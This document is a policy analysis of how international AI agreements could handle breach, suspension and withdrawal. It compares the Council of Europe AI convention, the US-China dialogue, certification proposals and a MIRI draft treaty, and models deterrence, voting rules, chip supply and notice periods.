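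Leaving also has costs. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2025), in *The Consequences of IO Withdrawal for Exiting States*, find that withdrawal is associated with worse political risk ratings, fewer new treaties with other countries and a lower chance of winning a temporary seat on the UN Security Council. The economic costs were limited on average, which they suggest is partly because governments tend to leave when they expect to lose little. The average may therefore understate what a government would lose by leaving an organization it depends on.

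Past rates may be a poor guide to the current American withdrawals. In January 2026 the Trump administration announced plans to leave 66 international bodies. Only six meet the dataset's definition of a formal organization, according to Good Authority, but the United States had never left more than two such organizations in one year. The list did not include the UN itself or the World Bank, where the United States has far more influence.

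### When an exit endangers the organization

One state's exit doesn't usually lead others to leave, but a powerful member's exit can. After Britain left the UN Industrial Development Organization in 2012, eight more countries had left by 2017. The organization survived, as it had in the 1990s after losing the United States and a quarter of its budget.

The survival study examines whether withdrawals make an organization more likely to die. An organization counts as dead if it closes its headquarters, falls below three members or stops holding general meetings for ten years. Of 532 organizations, 136 died between 1909 and 2014. The main models use 485 of them, with 16,188 yearly observations, and estimate how a withdrawal changes an organization's risk of dying the following year. They control for the organization's region, size and purpose, and for the world wars.

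The estimates can be converted into approximate changes in risk:

| Withdrawal | Estimated change in the risk of death | 95 percent range |
|---|---|---|
| By any member | 1.6 times as high | 0.4 to 6.4 times |
| For each additional member leaving | 1.3 times as high | 0.7 to 2.5 times |
| By a founding member | 5.3 times as high | 1.4 to 20 times |

Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas conclude that the average withdrawal doesn't hasten an organization's death, but that a founding member's withdrawal does. The estimated range for the average withdrawal is wide enough to include a large increase in risk, so the data don't establish whether ordinary withdrawals are dangerous or safe.

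The estimate for founders is also very uncertain. Only about 0.7 percent of organizations close in a given year, and the dataset contains 74 withdrawals by founders, so the result probably depends on a handful of closures. A founder's exit may also be a symptom of decline. OCAM, an organization of former French colonies in Africa, lost several founders in the 1960s and 1970s before closing in 1985. Its members disagreed about its purpose and their relations with France, and those disagreements seem to explain both the exits and the closure.

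More surprisingly, organizations appear safer after an economically powerful member leaves. The study counts a member as powerful if its economy is among the organization's top three or in the top 20 percent. It suggests that the remaining members may unite, or that the organization may reform and win the state back. Both have happened, but the statistical evidence is weaker than it looks. The model puts the risk of death at practically zero, almost certainly because no organization in the sample died in the year after such an exit. With about 100 exits and a normal death rate of 0.7 percent, fewer than one death would be expected anyway. Longer-term tests gave mostly similar results, and only five of the 51 organizations that lost a powerful member eventually died.

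One of those five was the International Bauxite Association, whose members produced bauxite, the ore used to make aluminum. Australia, which mined about 30 percent of the world's supply, announced in 1991 that it was leaving, and the association later dissolved for lack of members and money. A major member's exit probably does more harm to a club that needs to cover most of a market than to one that mainly shares information.

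The evidence on several members leaving together is also less settled than the published result suggests. An earlier draft by von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, *When is Withdrawal from International Organizations Deadly?*, used data from 1815 to 2014 and found that an organization's risk of dying rose as more members left. The published study, which starts in 1909 because no organization in the data died before then, finds no significant increase. Because the result changed between versions, it should not reassure a club facing several exits at once. Survival is also a low standard, since an organization can keep its headquarters and hold meetings long after it has stopped doing anything useful.

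### What the data cannot show about suspension

The biggest problem in judging suspension is that when the threat works, there is no suspension to count. Suppose ten governments consider breaking a club's rules. Eight hold back because they fear suspension. The other two go ahead, are suspended and refuse to change. A study of suspensions would find that the penalty failed both times, even though the rule prevented eight violations out of ten. The study would have the same data if the rule had prevented none.

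Some governments also leave before the club can act. In 2016 the Commonwealth warned the Maldives that it faced suspension unless it made progress on democracy, and the Maldives withdrew. It rejoined in 2020 after a change of government. A dataset records this as a withdrawal, although the threat of suspension caused it. Counting only suspensions therefore misses some of the governments most determined not to comply, as well as those that complied early.

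The states that remain in the data differ from the rest in ways that bias the results in opposite directions. Organizations more often suspend weak states, which have more to lose from a bad reputation, so the estimated damage may be larger than a powerful state would suffer. If organizations also tend to suspend the worst offenders, the estimated effect on reform may be too low, because those governments were the least likely to change. Comparing governments that narrowly escaped suspension with those that were narrowly suspended would help, but there are probably too few close votes for a reliable answer.

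It is also unclear how far the findings apply to security treaties. Most suspensions in the data followed coups or attacks on democracy, which are usually public, but a government can hide a weapons program for years. Complying with a security treaty may also be easier, unless a government believes its survival depends on the weapon. It can close a laboratory or admit inspectors and stay in office, whereas a military ruler who restores democracy may lose power and go to prison.

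## What AI agreements and draft treaties say about breach and exit

No international agreement on AI currently lets its members suspend a state for breaking its commitments. The main treaty has not taken effect, and the other arrangements are too informal to have a membership to revoke. Researchers have proposed much tougher agreements. Under one, a state that failed certification would lose trade, and under another, members could attack its data centers.

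### The Council of Europe's AI convention

The Council of Europe, which expelled Russia in 2022, also sponsors the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law, which is open to some states outside the Council. By late October 2026, 20 states and the EU had signed it, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. The signatories include the United States, Britain and Japan, but not China. Only the EU had ratified it, a step the Council of Europe (2026) announced on 15 May. The convention takes effect after five ratifications, including at least three by Council members, so it needs at least four more.

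The convention (Council of Europe, 2024) requires each party to report within two years on how it applies the rules, and periodically after that. A Conference of the Parties discusses problems, makes recommendations and helps settle disputes. The articles on follow-up give the Conference no power to penalize a party for breaking the convention.

One clause allows the Conference to restrict the participation of a party that the Council of Europe has expelled for a serious violation of the Council's Statute. The Conference can do the same to a non-member if the Committee of Ministers has cut off relations with it on comparable grounds. A state that ignored the AI convention but stayed in good standing with the Council would keep its right to participate. The clause does not specify the majority needed, so the rules of procedure, which the parties must adopt by consensus, would presumably set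 it.

A party can leave at any time without giving a reason. Its exit takes effect on the first day of the month after a three-month wait, so notice received on 10 January would take effect on 1 May. The convention has no clause on obligations that survive exit, so the defaults in the Vienna Convention apply.

Stronger penalties would not help much against the most dangerous projects, because the convention covers few of them. It excludes national defence and does not require parties to apply it to activities that protect their national security. It also mostly excludes research on systems that are not yet available for use. A government that secretly trained a dangerous military system might not be in breach.

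### Arrangements without a membership to lose

The international network of AI safety institutes, set up in 2024, is made up of government bodies that study and test advanced AI. It is based on a mission statement, not a treaty, and has no formal procedure for suspending a member. The other members could still stop inviting an institute to joint tests, much as the G7 stopped meeting with Russia.

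In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold talks that the White House calls the Super Intelligence Dialogue, and to open a channel for AI incidents. The next exchange was due by November, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). The White House said the dialogue was meant to "exchange views on risks and benefits", as quoted in Mint's *US-China set up SI Dialogue to discuss AI incidents*. China gave a similar account, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*. Neither government announced any penalty or exit terms.

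There is also little yet for either side to breach. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that both governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents, then agree on which ones to tell each other about. Yeni Şafak's *China hails US AI dialogue as pathway for global governance* reports that the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, has suggested later talks could cover protocols for AI agents that nobody can control. Such a protocol could contain duties that a government might break. But suspension would still make little sense in a club of two, because suspending one member would leave the other with nobody to meet.

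The White House accord of September 2026 is a voluntary agreement with six technology companies. It binds no state, so no state could be suspended from it.

### Trade only with certified countries

Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, proposed that a state should lose trade if it failed to regulate AI properly. A new International AI Organization (IAIO) would certify countries, not individual companies or projects. A country could fail certification because its rules were too weak or because it did not enforce them, according to *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, a summary from the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organization.

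Certified countries could then use two kinds of trade restriction against uncertified ones:

- **Import bans.** They would refuse goods whose supply chains include AI from an uncertified country.
- **Export controls.** They would stop selling it what it needs to build AI, such as specialized chips.

Trager and colleagues suggest that applying both restrictions could be a condition of certification. If so, a country that kept selling chips to an uncertified one would risk losing its own certificate. The Kimberley Process restricts trade in a similar way. Trager and colleagues name FATF and the United Nations agencies for civil aviation and shipping as models.

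An advantage of this design is that a country cannot escape the penalty by leaving. A country that withdrew would be uncertified and face the same restrictions as one that had failed certification. It could presumably return by fixing its rules and applying again, which is a clearer route than Russia has back into FATF.

The abstract leaves open how the IAIO would vote, how much notice a departing state must give and which duties would continue after it leaves. If certified countries had to agree unanimously to withdraw a certificate, a state's allies could protect it, as Russia's allies reportedly kept it off FATF's blacklist. The import ban could also be hard to apply, since a factory may use AI to design or inspect goods that contain no AI. And because the proposal covers civilian AI, a country with a military AI project might keep its certificate.

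A later review, *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), recommends a treaty that would give the safety institutes more authority. Developers using more than a set amount of computing power would have to undergo audits, and the institutes could pause work whose risks were unacceptable. Such a pause would stop a project without affecting the state's membership.

### The MIRI draft and its two leading members

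Much more severe penalties appear in a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit whose leaders expect superintelligent AI built with current methods to cause human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) defines superintelligence as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Parties would promise not to build it, and would stop well short of it because nobody can reliably predict a new system's abilities.

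The draft uses the number of calculations in a training run as a rough measure of danger and bans runs above 10²⁴. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ need approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and smaller runs need none. The draft also bans further training above 10²³ on systems that existed before the agreement.

Parties would have 120 days to move any group of AI chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s into declared facilities open to inspection. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Running at full speed, they would take about a week to perform 10²² calculations and two years to perform 10²⁴. Inspectors would also interview researchers, and members would offer asylum to whistleblowers.

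The coalition would try to include nearly every country, but the United States and China would run it as the first members of an Executive Council. The Council would act by consensus and could amend the agreement without the other parties' consent. Scher and colleagues justify this by citing the two countries' lead in AI and the need for quick decisions. The benefit of membership is supervised access to AI hardware, which states outside the agreement would lose.

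Taiwan, which makes most of the world's AI chips, would need a special arrangement because of its disputed status. Scher and colleagues suggest it could declare itself bound by the agreement's principles and accept inspections, as it does with the NPT. But the draft's withdrawal clause covers only parties, so Taiwan would need its own exit terms.

### What happens after a breach

A party that suspects a violation notifies the accused state, the Council and the head of the agreement's technical body. The accused state has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to answer it. This is far quicker than the Vienna Convention's default procedure.

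If the Council then finds a violation, it can order more monitoring, make the state give up AI hardware, call for sanctions or recommend what the draft calls Protective Actions. The articles on disputes, governance and withdrawal give the Council no power to suspend or expel a party. That may be sensible, because expulsion could free a state from the bans the other parties most want it to obey.

The voting rule is a bigger problem because consensus requires the accused state's agreement if it sits on the Council. The United States and China could therefore each block a finding against itself. Each could also block a challenge inspection (a short-notice inspection of a suspected site), which requires consensus too. The EU and the Arab League avoid this problem by excluding the accused state from the vote. In a council of two, that would let either member find the other in breach by itself,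 so the exclusion rule would work better in a larger council.

The draft partly gets around these vetoes by letting the United States and China do their own intelligence work and giving both all the technical body's information. It also lets any party take Protective Actions without a vote if it has credible evidence that a state or group is trying to build superintelligence, or is about to. These actions include cyber sabotage, seizing chips and military strikes on AI hardware. They are meant as a last resort, so except in urgent cases a state should first try other measures, such as sanctions or an appeal to the UN Security Council.

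A state that takes Protective Actions must publicly explain what it is targeting and when it will stop. It may not use them to take territory or change a government. The other parties promise not to retaliate against measured action, and the Council reviews each case afterward. But an attacker that sat on the Council could veto a finding that its attack was unjustified, so the draft makes it harder to order a Council member to accept extra monitoring than to bomb its data centers.

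Scher and colleagues reply that governments would probably consider force in such an emergency whatever the treaty said. They think stating the threat openly makes it a better deterrent and lets the treaty set limits on force. The legal basis is doubtful, because they rely on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, which refers to an armed attack, and many lawyers would deny that training an AI system is one. The promise not to retaliate would also not bind a country that never joined.

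### How a state could leave

The MIRI draft takes its test for withdrawal, "extraordinary events", from Article X of the NPT, but requires twelve months' notice instead of three. During that year the departing state must make itself unable to build dangerous AI. It has to move its large chip clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment to a place abroad approved by the Council, or permanently disable them. After leaving, it can still face Protective Actions if there is credible evidence that it is trying to build superintelligence.

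Scher and colleagues say these terms go beyond what they could readily find in past treaties. The important change is that the terms apply before a state breaks the rules or leaves, whereas most proposals to strengthen the NPT would take effect only afterward, when the state has less reason to cooperate. However, the withdrawal article doesn't delay a state's exit if its chips are still in the country, and it doesn't provide for inspections afterward. If the United States or China gave notice, it would apparently keep its seat on the Council and be able to reject every proposed destination for its own chips.

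The commentary on the draft acknowledges that sanctions did not stop North Korea after it left the NPT and offers several stronger options. The United States and China could install switches that let each permanently shut down the other's chips. New chips could require regular permission from several countries to keep working. Members could keep important hardware in third countries, which could seize or destroy it if the owner withdrew. Scher and colleagues left these options out of the draft to keep its deterrents to a minimum.

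| Text | Who decides on a penalty | Withheld benefit | Notice period | Duties after exit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe AI convention | The Conference, after the Council of Europe has expelled a state or cut off relations; majority not specified | Participation in the Conference | Three to four months | No clause |
| US-China dialogue | No procedure announced | Talks and incident reports | None announced | None announced |
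| Trager and colleagues | The IAIO; no voting rule in the abstract | Trade in AI products and inputs | Not in the abstract | Not in the abstract |
| Scher and colleagues | The Council by consensus, or any party acting alone for Protective Actions | AI chips and chipmaking equipment | Twelve months | No continuing inspections in the exit clause; Protective Actions remain possible |

### Objections to the MIRI draft

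One objection that Scher and colleagues discuss is that their draft is too lenient because it lets AI chips continue to exist. A state that broke the agreement could move quickly, whereas rebuilding the industry from nothing might take a decade or more. They reply that they wanted to preserve safe uses of AI, and that good verification and a willingness to enforce the rules would probably be enough.

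Better training methods could make this problem worse. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, training that takes 10²⁴ calculations today would take about 4 × 10²¹ after five years, which 16 H100s could perform in about three days. A departing state may keep chip clusters of that size. This is one reason the draft also bans research that would make AI more capable, though such research is harder to detect than a large data center.

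Another objection is that tracking chips and researchers could help authoritarian governments. Scher and colleagues accept this risk but think the alternative is worse, because ten people or fewer might otherwise control superintelligence. A smaller country might still worry about joining, because the Council could change the country's obligations without its consent, and the country would have to give up its large chip clusters to leave. Scher and colleagues expect most governments to join anyway once they understand the danger, with sanctions for some that refuse.

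They also concede that the political will for such an agreement does not exist, and propose building up to it in stages, starting with transparency and confidence-building measures. The US-China dialogue might be an early step. But Chris McGuire, a former official at the US National Security Council, said the September summit's modest results may be close to the most the current relationship allows, VOA reported.

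## Whether suspension could hold an AI agreement together

The two research proposals would put pressure on a government by taking away trade or AI chips. This deters a government only if it expects to lose more than it would gain by breaking the agreement. A rough estimate of the expected loss multiplies five quantities:

chance of detection × chance that the club acts × share of benefits withheld × yearly benefit × years before the member has a substitute

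### When the penalty outweighs the gain

Suppose membership is worth $40 billion a year to a country that could gain $25 billion by secretly training a forbidden AI system. The other members have an 80 percent chance of detecting the project and, if they do, a 60 percent chance of agreeing to act. If they act, they would withhold half the benefits of membership, which the country would need three years to replace. These numbers are invented, but changing them one at a time shows which ones matter.

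| Case | Calculation | Expected loss (billions) | More than the gain of $25 billion? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting assumptions | 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.5 × 40 × 3 | $28.8 | Yes, narrowly |
| Substitute after one year | 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.5 × 40 × 1 | $9.6 | No |
| Substitute after one year, automatic action | 0.8 × 1 × 0.5 × 40 × 1 | $16 | No |
| Detection half as likely | 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.5 × 40 × 3 | $14.4 | No |

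If a suspended member can develop a substitute in one year instead of three, its loss falls by two-thirds, and even penalizing every detected violation can't make up for that. A careful defector would also start work on its substitute before breaking the rules, so part of the three years would have passed before the penalty began.

The largest loss that suspension could impose is $120 billion, and that assumes detection and action are certain and the club withholds everything. No suspension rule would deter a government that expected to gain more than that, and some governments might. *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 article by the AI company Anthropic, calls the incentive to defect quietly "enormous", because whoever continues while the others pause could inherit the lead.

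Others doubt that a state would gain much by breaking an agreement. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) treats the race to superintelligence as a trust dilemma, in which each state would rather hold back as long as the others do. If that is right and governments act rationally, an agreement would need little enforcement. But every government would have to believe that winning the race is dangerous even for the winner. A leader who thinks his scientists can control the system will still want to win, and the other members can't be sure what he thinks.

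### Why larger clubs find it harder to act

The 60 percent chance of action depends on the voting rule and on who is in the club. Suppose every member except the accused must agree, and each is 98 percent likely to do so, independently of the rest. The chance that they all agree is then 87 percent in a club of 8 and 59 percent in a club of 27.

Governments don't decide independently, and this can push the result either way. Clear evidence of a breach might persuade nearly all of them at once, making a large club more united than calculated. But the accused state's allies tend to refuse together. Suppose six of the 26 others vote as a bloc and are as likely to protect the accused as to penalize it. The chance of unanimity is then about 33 percent. If two-thirds were enough, the club would need only 18 votes, which the 20 members outside the bloc would almost always provide. The chance of action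 would be above 99 percent, although a bloc of nine could still prevent it.

A lower threshold has its own weakness, because an outvoted member may ignore the decision. *Self Enforcing Voting in International Organizations* (Maggi and Morelli, 2003) models organizations that have no outside body to enforce their votes, and finds that unanimity is the best rule under a wide range of conditions. In an AI agreement, the effect of a suspension would depend heavily on which members voted for it. If 25 governments voted to cut off a defector and the one that supplied its chips voted no, the defector might keep nearly all its benefits. Requiring the main suppliers' consent would solve that problem but give each of them a veto.

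Unanimity also encourages members to hold out for concessions, as Orbán did with his vetoes in the EU. *Commitment and Conflict in Multilateral Bargaining* (Miettinen and Vanberg, 2023) models bargaining in which players can declare in advance that they will reject any offer below a certain level. Under unanimity, the players can reach an efficient deal only if there are few enough of them and the declarations are likely enough to bind.

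Even governments that want to punish a breach may wait for someone else to start. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026), which uses American pressure on Denmark over Greenland as its example, describes enforcement inside NATO as an assurance game. A member that acts alone loses more than it gains, but acting together is worthwhile. Two outcomes are therefore stable. Either every government enforces the rule or none does, depending on what each expects the others to do.

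### Votes, automatic penalties and independent panels

An automatic penalty could help with the waiting problem, because no government would have to act first. It suits violations that are easy to check, such as missing a deadline for declaring chips or refusing to admit inspectors. In the starting example, making the penalty certain raises the expected loss from $28.8 billion to $48 billion. But members can decline to apply an automatic rule, as the UN General Assembly did in 1964.

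A fixed limit can also become outdated as training methods improve. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, use the term "enforcement breaking point" for the level of computing power at which a given policy stops working. An automatic penalty for exceeding a limit does not apply to a project that can now get the same results while staying under it.

Experts would have to judge less obvious breaches. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) lists several questions that a simple trigger can't settle, such as what to do about ambiguous signs of a violation, whether a cloud provider or its customer is to blame, and whether a government was behind a company's breach. An independent panel could investigate these. If it found that a company had acted alone, the club might cut off that company before penalizing the whole country.

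A panel needs access to evidence to do its job well. Four researchers from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, recently spent 11 weeks at Anthropic studying how much AI was speeding up the company's work. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted the most important evidence from their report because it considered that evidence proprietary. Outsiders therefore could not check the conclusion. A treaty panel would face the same problem with military secrets, and would probably need the right to show its evidence to at least some of the other members.

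The best arrangement may be for the panel to establish the facts and for the penalty then to start automatically unless two-thirds of the other members vote to stop it. The bloc of six would then have to find 12 more votes to save its ally. The World Trade Organization uses a similar rule, under which members adopt a ruling unless they all agree to reject it. The United States got around this by blocking the appointment of new appeal judges, and the appeals body has been unable to hear cases since 2019. A club that relied on a panel would need to prevent any one government from blocking appointments to it.

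### Which benefits the club can take back

AI benefits differ in how easily a club can withdraw them.

| Benefit | Can the club withdraw it? | What the defector keeps |
|---|---|---|
| New chips | Yes, by stopping deliveries | The chips it already has |
| Cloud computing | Yes, almost immediately | Models it trained and copied earlier |
| Maintenance and software updates | Yes, but the effect is gradual | Hardware that still works |
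| Joint evaluations of AI systems | Yes, though the others also lose information | Earlier results and test methods |
| Shared model weights | No | A complete working copy |
| Know-how | No | Everything its researchers have learned |

Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained AI system, and anyone who has them and suitable hardware can run it. A club that shares weights with a new member therefore cannot end the member's access by suspending it. The club could instead run the system on servers in another country and give the member remote access, which it could cut off. A joint AI laboratory, which *International Agreements on AI Safety* lists among the incentives researchers have proposed, raises a similar problem. The club could shut a defector's scientists out of future work, but they would keep what they had learned.

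Chips are in between, since a country that has imported enough can manage without new deliveries for a while. Scher and colleagues also discuss locks that can disable chips after delivery, which would let the club withdraw the benefit even from a country that already has the chips. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) lists such locks among possible penalties. But a government with good engineers might eventually bypass the locks, and many governments would refuse to build their economies on hardware that a rival could switch off.

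### How quickly a country can replace foreign chips

China offers the best evidence on substitutes, because the United States has restricted its access to advanced AI chips since 2022. Nvidia, the leading American designer, shipped 678,000 AI chips to China in the first half of 2026, 44 percent fewer than a year earlier. Huawei, its main Chinese rival, shipped 572,000, up from a little over 300,000. The figures are from the research firm IDC, as reported in The Standard's *Nvidia's China AI-chip share falls as Huawei closes gap, report finds* (2026). IDC's growth rates imply that total shipments in China rose by about 5 percent, so in number of chips, other suppliers more than made up for Nvidia's decline.

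They didn't necessarily make up for it in computing power. According to ServerNews' *Глава Huawei*, Eric Xu, the head of Huawei, acknowledges that Chinese chips are weaker than imported ones but says their supply is guaranteed. Much of the growth was in chips designed for particular tasks, such as running models that are already trained. Li (2026), in *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training*, reported that Nvidia still dominated the training of the most advanced models. How long a defector would need to find a substitute therefore depends on what it wants the chips for. After almost four years of restrictions, China still hasn't matched Nvidia in advanced training, but a country that only wanted to run existing models would have a substitute much sooner.

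China is also an unusually capable target. Most countries can't make advanced chips and would have to find another seller. Huawei can't yet supply many of them, because it can't meet demand even within China and exports to only a few customers. For now, a suspended middle power might wait several years for a good substitute, so suspension is a more serious threat to it than to China. That would change if Chinese production grew enough to supply other countries.

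Carrying out the threat also weakens it. Beijing responded to American restrictions by pushing its companies toward domestic chips and making them seek approval to import Nvidia's. When Washington later allowed sales of a better chip, the H200, Nvidia's first shipments to China made up less than 1 percent of its data center revenue. IDC couldn't say whether its numbers included banned chips that smugglers had brought in, so the share of benefits withheld is uncertain too. The episode suggests that a chip cutoff may work only once for a club, although these restrictions weren't a suspension from a club and China's own industrial policy explains some of the shift.

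### Notice periods and the speed of AI

AI may change a great deal during a departing state's notice period. According to Anthropic's June 2026 article, the length of tasks that AI can reliably complete, measured by how long they take a skilled person, has been doubling roughly every four months, compared with every seven months earlier.

Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, recommends four months' notice of withdrawal for an agreement that caps the computing power used in training. The aim is to let a member leave in time to stay ahead if a non-member obtains enough chips to catch up and starts building a data center. The fastest such data center project so far took about four months, and the fastest planned one at the largest scale would take twelve. Four months would be fairly short by past standards, at the 28th percentile of notice periods in 86 agreements.

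| Notice period | Example | Growth in task length if it doubles every four months | If it doubles every seven months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three months | NPT | 1.7 times | 1.3 times |
| Four months | Finke's proposal | 2 times | 1.5 times |
| One year | ICC, MIRI draft | 8 times | 3.3 times |
| Two years | OAS | 64 times | 11 times |

These are rough estimates of what AI developers might achieve without limits. A working agreement would slow that growth for members that complied, though Finke notes that better data and methods would still bring progress under a cap on computing power.

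The measure also has serious limits. It comes from METR's tests, and Anthropic's figure is for tasks that AI completes about half the time. One of the researchers behind the measure wrote in a January note for METR (2026) that the error had historically been about a factor of two in each direction. Most of the tasks involve software and research, and AI manages far shorter tasks when it has to operate a computer by looking at the screen. In a March analysis, METR (2026) added that the suite had only about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours.

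The same proportional increase in task length can also represent different amounts of progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) recalculated the results for 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people 2 minutes and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks is therefore much easier than going from 30-minute tasks to 5-hour tasks, though both are tenfold increases. An AI that can handle tasks eight times as long is not necessarily eight times as dangerous.

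Results from real work are less dramatic. OpenAI estimates in *Research acceleration* (2026) that its agents completed 46 percent of its two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own in October, up from 23 percent in March. METR had already estimated a time horizon of at least 16 hours for one of Anthropic's models this spring. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that forecasts based on METR's measure greatly overestimate what AI can do in practice, and that the gap is growing. But OpenAI's success rate doubled in seven months, which is fast compared with any treaty procedure.

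METR's latest update contains evidence for both views. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) adds in its full title that these capabilities are becoming harder to measure. METR's staff asked models to design new tests of AI and judged none of the results useful (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). Yet in a separate study at Anthropic, METR concluded that development there was already going very roughly twice as fast as in earlier years. Given this uncertainty, a club shouldn't write any one growth rate into its treaty. Reviewing the notice period every year or so would be safer.

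Finke argues for a short notice period so that a responsible member can react to an outsider. But a short period would also help a member that leaves to race ahead, so the remaining members have reason to want a long one. One solution is for the club to stop chip deliveries as soon as a member gives notice, but keep that member's duties and inspections in force for a full year. A responsible member would dislike these terms, so the treaty might let the others shorten the year by vote if an outsider really was catching up.

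The club's own procedures matter at least as much as the exit clause. If the length of tasks that AI can complete doubles every four months, it would grow about 13-fold in the fifteen months the IAEA's Board took to report Iran.

### The case for and against excluding a defector

The best argument for excluding a defector is that a club that kept delivering chips to a state training a forbidden system would be helping to build what the club was set up to prevent. Cutting off the supply would slow the project even if the threat of exclusion had failed as a deterrent and the government never changed its mind. If a defector kept all its benefits, the other members would also have little reason to go on limiting their own companies. Scher and colleagues worry that one country's decision to race would lead others to follow. The agreement might then remain formally in force with nobody obeying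 it.

Opponents of exclusion can argue that members might lose the ability to monitor the expelled state's AI project. Koopmanschap and Barten start from the principle that any computing capacity large enough to violate an agreement must be under a control regime. Expelling a state that already has that many chips would remove them from the regime. The state might also form a rival group with others that resented the club's rules, and the two groups could end up racing each other.

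Whether a rival group is likely to form depends on who would lead it. China could offer partners few advanced chips as long as Huawei can't meet demand at home, while a group led by the United States could offer most of the world's best chips. Exclusion also influences a great power less than it does a small country. Finke assumes that without technical means to halt each other's AI development, great powers would comply mainly to protect their reputations. Once expelled, such a state has already suffered most of the damage to its reputation, so it has less reason to hold back.

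Much of this disagreement is about expulsion, not penalties in general. A club can stop shipping chips to a member while keeping it bound by the rules and open to inspection, much as FATF kept Russia's duties in force after suspending its membership. The two sides would still disagree if the member responded by throwing out the inspectors.

### Testing milder penalties, lasting inspections and a way back

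Graduated demotion would start with small penalties and increase them. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* proposes starting with requests for clarification and focused investigations, then moving to more intrusive checks, and then to temporary shutdowns of computing clusters and partial penalties. A smaller penalty can deter more than a larger one if members are more likely to impose it. A 95 percent chance of losing 35 percent of the benefits is an expected loss of about $31.9 billion, compared with $28.8 billion for a 60 percent chance of losing half.

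A temporary shutdown adds to the defector's losses and also reduces its gains. But someone has to make the government comply, and a long series of steps would give the defector time to continue. Five steps of two months each would give it ten months. The club should therefore be able to skip steps when the evidence is clear or the project is close to completion.

**Inspections that continue after membership ends** are easy to write into a treaty but hard to carry out against a government's will. The club could use the benefits it hasn't yet withheld to keep them going. In the example, the suspended country still receives $20 billion a year, which the club could make conditional on continued access for inspectors. A country can't hide the expulsion of inspectors, so an automatic penalty would suit this breach well. The country would lose another $60 billion over three years, or $20 billion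 if it had a substitute after one year. If the club had withheld everything for the first breach, it would have no benefits left to withhold when the country expelled the inspectors.

The location of AI hardware could also help. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests using export controls and energy policy to keep the hardware in cooperative countries. Inspectors there would not need the defector's permission. This would work if the defector rents computing power abroad, but hardly if it has large data centers at home.

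**A defined path to reinstatement** gives the defector, or its next government, a reason to stop, but it weakens deterrence if it is too quick. A country that expects to recover its benefits after a year faces the same $9.6 billion loss as one that finds a substitute in a year. Unlike a government that hands back territory or restores a parliament, an AI defector can keep most of what it gained, because nobody can prove that it has deleted every copy of a model's weights.

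The conditions would therefore have to limit further gains. The club might require the country to stop the project, declare all its large clusters and accept extra inspections, then restore its benefits in stages as inspectors confirmed each step. Finke's trade-off between accuracy and ease of verification applies here too. A condition such as "no longer dangerous" would be accurate but nearly impossible to verify, while "all chips at declared sites for a year" is easier to check but might miss the real danger. Anthropic argues that a pause is credible only if its terms specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who decides. A suspension needs the same terms, and the club should settle them before it has a particular defector in mind.

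### When the defector is a leading AI power

These rules would be least effective against the United States and China. The United States controls many of the benefits that the club would withhold. Other countries have some leverage, because a Taiwanese company manufactures Nvidia's most advanced chips and a Dutch company makes the machines needed to produce them. But Taiwan relies on American weapons, and the Netherlands is a NATO ally. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* argues that enforcement inside an alliance is harder than deterring outsiders, and the alliance's strongest member can hardly lead the response to its own breach. If the chance of the club acting fell to 20 percent and it could withhold only a tenth of the benefits, the expected loss in the example would be about $1.9 billion.

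The United States already withholds the most useful benefit from China, better access to chips, so suspending China from a club that had never provided it would change very little. For the threat of suspension to matter, an agreement would first have to offer something valuable, such as supervised use of advanced hardware. Many American officials would oppose this because the access might help China catch up. Cloud computing or licensed chips would reduce that risk because the supplier could cut them off, but Beijing would have good reason not to depend on them.

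The main benefit either power could withhold from the other is its own restraint. If one defected, the other would resume its own program, and both would again face the dangers that had led them to sign. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) examines a race between two states or blocs in these terms and concludes that good verification would probably make an agreement more stable, because a defector would find it harder to build a large lead. The agreement also becomes more stable the more it reduces the risk of catastrophe, since a state that left would give up more of its own security.

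This sort of deterrence needs no vote, but it works only if the breach is discovered while the other side can still catch up. A renewed race would also endanger countries that had kept their promises. For the United States and China, early detection and the power to pause a suspicious project would probably do more than any rule on suspension. The club could still suspend smaller members, as long as both countries cooperated in withholding the chips.
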